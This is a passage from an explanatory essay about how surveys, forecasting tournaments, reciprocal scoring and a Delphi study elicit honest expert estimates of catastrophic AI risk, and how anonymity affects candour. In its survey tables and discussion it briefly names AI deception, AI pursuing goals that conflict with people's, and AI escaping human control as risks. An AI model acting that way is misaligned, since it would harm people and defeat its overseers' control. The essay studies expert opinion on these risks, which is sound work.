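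An AI survey would also have to divide p(doom) into a few ranges, because the truth serum needs a fixed set of answers. Its scoring doesn't account for how close the ranges are to one another. As a result, in Lehmann's study of energy price forecasts, experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11 to 25 per cent, or by at least 51 per cent, would have earned high scores, while those who predicted 26 to 50 per cent would have scored below zero. Similarly, an expert who gave a p(doom) of 30 per cent could score lower than both one who gave 10 per cent and one who gave 60.

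The size of the reward is a bigger obstacle. In the table of expected scores above, a worried researcher gains about 0.30 points by telling the truth instead of lying, which is worth about $30 at $100 a point. If she would lose $1.8 million by being identified and fired, as in the earlier example of unvested shares, the reward is large enough only if the chance of that is below about 1 in 60,000. To outweigh a 1 per cent chance, the organisers would have to pay about $60,000 a point. Protecting her identity would be far cheaper, so rewards can supplement anonymity but can't replace it.

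Paying people can also weaken anonymity, since the organisers need to know where to send the money. They could pay through random codes or donate to charity, as John and colleagues did, but respondents may care less about a donation than about being paid themselves.

A respondent may also care more about how governments use the results than about her bonus. Lehmann notes that most of these methods assume she doesn't. A researcher who hopes to encourage or prevent regulation may be willing to give up $30 to do so.

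A trial would have to be large to detect an effect like the one among psychologists. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 33.0 to 36.6 per cent on a single yes-or-no question, it would need about 2,700 people in each group, and one such group would be larger than AI Impacts' whole 2024 sample. The trial would also need a group that makes predictions without a reward for honesty, because Schoenegger and Verheyen's results suggest that predicting colleagues' answers may itself change what people say.

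## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Many questions about AI, such as whether a system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, will have answers within a few years, so organisers can score forecasts against events. Nobody could be rewarded after the fact for correctly forecasting extinction, which is why the Bayesian truth serum scores answers against other answers.

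### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, turns the payment formula described earlier into a penalty. The penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20 per cent receives a penalty of 0.8² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't.

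A forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right comes from her own uncertainty, and she can't avoid it. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if she says what she believes. The table applies this to a researcher who believes 20 per cent and has agreed to pay $1,000 for each point of penalty.

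| What she says | Expected penalty | Expected cost of not saying 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1600 | $0 |
| 18% | 0.1604 | $0.40 |
| 15% | 0.1625 | $2.50 |
| 10% | 0.1700 | $10 |
| 2% | 0.1924 | $32.40 |

Saying 2 per cent instead of 20 raises her expected penalty from 0.16 to about 0.19. If the lower figure pleases her employer and she values that at more than $32, she does better by misreporting. Small distortions barely raise the expected penalty, because the increase depends on the square of the gap between the probability she reports and the one she believes.

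The lower figure will also usually look more accurate afterwards. If she is right that the chance is 20 per cent, there is an 80 per cent chance that the event won't happen, in which case a forecast of 2 per cent will score better than her honest forecast of 20 per cent.

If a forecaster habitually understates probabilities, her record over many questions will show it, because events she puts at 2 per cent will happen, say, a fifth of the time. But this only deters her from misreporting on questions that get answered. She could forecast a hundred benchmark results honestly, earn a reputation for accuracy, and still misreport her p(doom).

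### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply these methods to extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported in 2023. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. The recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said teams would write explanations meant to change others' minds.

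Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament made their own forecasts, then refined them and their written reasons in teams over four stages. The institute paid for accuracy on short-range questions and gave prizes for persuasive reasons. In a comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one participant recalled his teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Someone who put the risk at 20 per cent could therefore argue for that figure without most teammates knowing who they were.

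Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100:

| Event | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 of the experts were AI specialists, so their medians are much less certain than those of the 88 superforecasters who answered.

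Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite payments for sharing their best arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that most still didn't want to change their answers.

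Participants blamed the format for some of this. One doubted that such complex topics could be discussed well in comment threads and had wanted calls instead. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He couldn't get sceptics to look closely enough at recent progress to see why he disagreed with them. Another commenter said that 51 per cent of experts and 19 per cent of superforecasters had dropped out, which left fewer experts to persuade.

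Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on long-range questions because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits deliberate exaggeration in forecasts that nobody could check. A person could also honestly expect little harm by 2024 and a disaster by 2100 because she expects the dangerous systems to come later.

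The same worried participants overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. They evidently didn't think they were a tiny minority, so fear of being alone probably didn't keep them quiet.

Sincere disagreement is the best explanation for the gap between the two groups. Participants who had been hiding their views at work could easily state them under a username, yet the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction remained about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups also differed in background, with about 42 per cent of experts having attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. People who volunteer to spend months discussing extinction may also not be typical of their fields.

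Only part of the disagreement was about whether powerful AI is coming. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent, still a sixfold gap.

The groups agreed more about what to do. Hadshar reports that both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes. A person can therefore have a low p(doom) and sincerely want more work on safety, so we shouldn't assume that someone who expresses both views is hiding something.

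### How accurate were they?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

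Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so trusting the best short-run forecasters would not settle the argument about extinction. Waiting until 2100 won't help much either because, as Astral Codex Ten noted, humanity's survival would hardly distinguish a forecast of 3 per cent from one of 0.4 per cent. The Brier scores of those two forecasts would differ by less than a thousandth of a point.

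### Why a wrong forecast can be sincere

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks experts about AI's progress and effects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

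These dates may be too late. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Low forecasts do not show that the experts are playing AI down. If forecasters honestly give 2.3 per cent to each of many independent events, about one in 43 of those events will happen. Forecasters can also be honestly wrong about how fast technology moves. The participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI progress were also too optimistic about green hydrogen. Experts' median forecast was that it would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. To show that a low forecast was insincere, we would need evidence that the same person gave a higher one when fewer people would learn of it.

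An accurate forecast can be insincere, too. The researcher who believes 20 per cent and says 2 will look wise if nothing happens.

A continuing panel surveys the same people each time, so it is better at detecting changes of mind than at detecting falsification. A panel of AI company staff, for example, could have shown whether the attack on Hugging Face changed their anonymous answers.

### Paying people to predict one another

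For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, a method that Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and colleagues introduced in 2021. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the groups' actual forecasts scored best. The organisers could calculate the scores without waiting decades to see what happened.

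Paying forecasters to predict one another's answers is meant to make them consider a question carefully, because anyone who expects the others to do so must do the same to predict their answers. But a forecaster earns just as much by correctly predicting a shared mistake. Suppose everyone in a group privately believes 20 per cent but expects the others to say 5. If each person submits a single number and is paid for matching the rest, they all say 5 and receive perfect scores.

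The tournament reduced this danger by collecting two forecasts from each participant. A researcher could enter 20 per cent as her own forecast and 3 per cent as her prediction of the experts' median, and only the second affected her reciprocal score. She therefore had no need to lie about her own forecast, though she was not paid to report it honestly.

The pressure to conform can return when analysts decide whose forecasts to trust. People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all AI experts. Hadshar says there is evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also forecast well in the short run. If they also forecast distant events well, that would be a reason to give more weight to the lower estimates.

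People with typical views may find it easier to predict typical answers. Suppose the median forecast is 3 per cent, and everyone assumes that others think roughly as they do. A forecaster who believes 30 per cent might predict a median of 20, while one who believes 1 per cent predicts 2. The second scores far better, though she may know no more about AI than the first. Hadshar adds that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. If participants learned that organisers gave more weight to high scorers, anyone with an unusual view would have a reason to report a more moderate one.

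### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organisers show everyone how the group answered and why, and the experts can revise their answers. Nobody has to contradict a senior colleague face to face or publicly admit to a change of mind.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI pursuing its own goals. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.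 They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, then assuming "pragmatic" ones.

The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
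| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, all 24 still had at least a 5 per cent probability.

These figures are far higher than the 2022 tournament's, in which the median AI expert gave a 0.35 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The main reason is probably that the two defined catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or comparable social harm, while the tournament required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, so an expert could honestly give both answers.

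The panel also rated who was most exposed to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. It judged users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it the most responsible. When panel members chose up to three top concerns from the full list, no risk received a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent.

Only nine panellists worked at frontier AI companies, or 4 per cent of those who stated their type of organisation. The view that developers bear so much of the responsibility therefore comes almost entirely from people outside those companies. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that asking panellists to rate only risks in their own specialities may have raised their estimates further.

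### Does feedback inform people or pull them towards the group?

Suppose five experts begin with estimates of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. They see the results, and each moves halfway to the median of 10. Their new estimates are 6, 7.5, 10, 15 and 25. The range has halved and the average has fallen from 15.4 to 12.7 per cent, although nobody has offered any new facts. A reader who saw only the final round would greatly overestimate how much the experts agreed at first.

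The experts may still be sincere. In a Delphi study, nobody can punish or praise a person for her answer, so she has little reputational reason to conform. If she changes her answer because she trusts the others' judgement, the new figure is honest but contains less independent information than her first. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described making this kind of change. After reading the tournament's results, he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33 per cent to between 20 and 25, though he found many of the sceptics' arguments poor. He also worried that if everyone reports an estimate already adjusted towards other people's, listeners will count the same opinions more than once.

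Saeri and colleagues showed their panel charts of how the group had answered. They also shared the experts' anonymous comments, with summaries, which could give someone a reason to change their answer beyond knowing where others stood. Some experts clearly felt free to disagree with what they read. One expressed surprise that more people didn't consider the arts at very high risk from toxic content, and linked to a news investigation as evidence. Another complained that other experts overlooked how often users provoke such content.

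After three rounds, the Delphi experts still differed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and the tournament's participants were still far apart after four months. Neither result suggests that feedback makes people give up firm views on extreme risks. But some of the experts' remaining disagreement could be inertia, because the Delphi organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

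An experiment could separate the effect of seeing other panellists' answers from the effect of reading their arguments. Organisers would show a random third of the panel only the chart, another third only the comments, and the rest neither, then ask everyone again. Changes in the first group's answers would measure the influence of the numbers alone, and larger changes in the second group would suggest that the arguments mattered. Until someone does this for AI risk, organisers should publish the first-round answers alongside the final ones.

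### What each format does to the cost of candour

The table compares the formats for a researcher who privately believes 20 per cent and whose employer would prefer to hear 2.

| Format | Who can connect her with her estimate | What she gains by being honest | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named forecasts with Brier scores | Everyone | A slightly better expected score, if the question gets an answer | Her employer's reaction |
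| Team tournament under usernames | The organisers, and any teammate who recognises her | Prizes for persuading others, and a better score on short-range questions | Weeks of defending an unpopular figure |
| Reciprocal scoring with two separate numbers | The same people | Nothing for her own estimate | Organisers may trust her less for being unusual |
| Delphi study | The organisers | Nothing, except that others may read her reasons | The sight of her estimate far from the group's |

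As with the Bayesian truth serum, anonymity does more than payment to make experts candid. A Delphi study doesn't pay experts, but it hides their answers from the people they fear.

Dissenting is easier in a Delphi study than in a team tournament, though both are anonymous. In a tournament, a dissenter argues under one username for months, and a colleague on the same team may recognise her favourite arguments. Forecasting also takes time, and one participant in 2022 noted that a single forecast on pandemics had taken about 90 minutes. In the Delphi study, she could write one comment and never return to it, and the published comments have no labels linking those by the same person.

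A tournament is better than a Delphi panel at showing why people disagree, because participants can question one another's reasons, and someone who merely repeats the accepted view may have to defend it. Her teammates could tell her that her forecast of 2 per cent makes no sense given her other forecasts, such as a high chance that AI escapes human control. A Delphi panellist can more easily ignore such a comment.

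Participation in an expert panel can itself be public. Saeri and colleagues list many of their panellists as co-authors, though others chose to remain anonymous. Only nine panellists came from frontier AI companies and two from Africa, so publishing individual answers with the panellists' type of employer and region could identify people, as in the earlier example of the safety team.

Staff at frontier AI companies have the most to gain from this protection, but neither project included many of them. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the small fraction of participants he met in 2022. Most people in both projects could already discuss AI risk fairly freely, so their answers can't show how much the companies' staff would say under the same protection.
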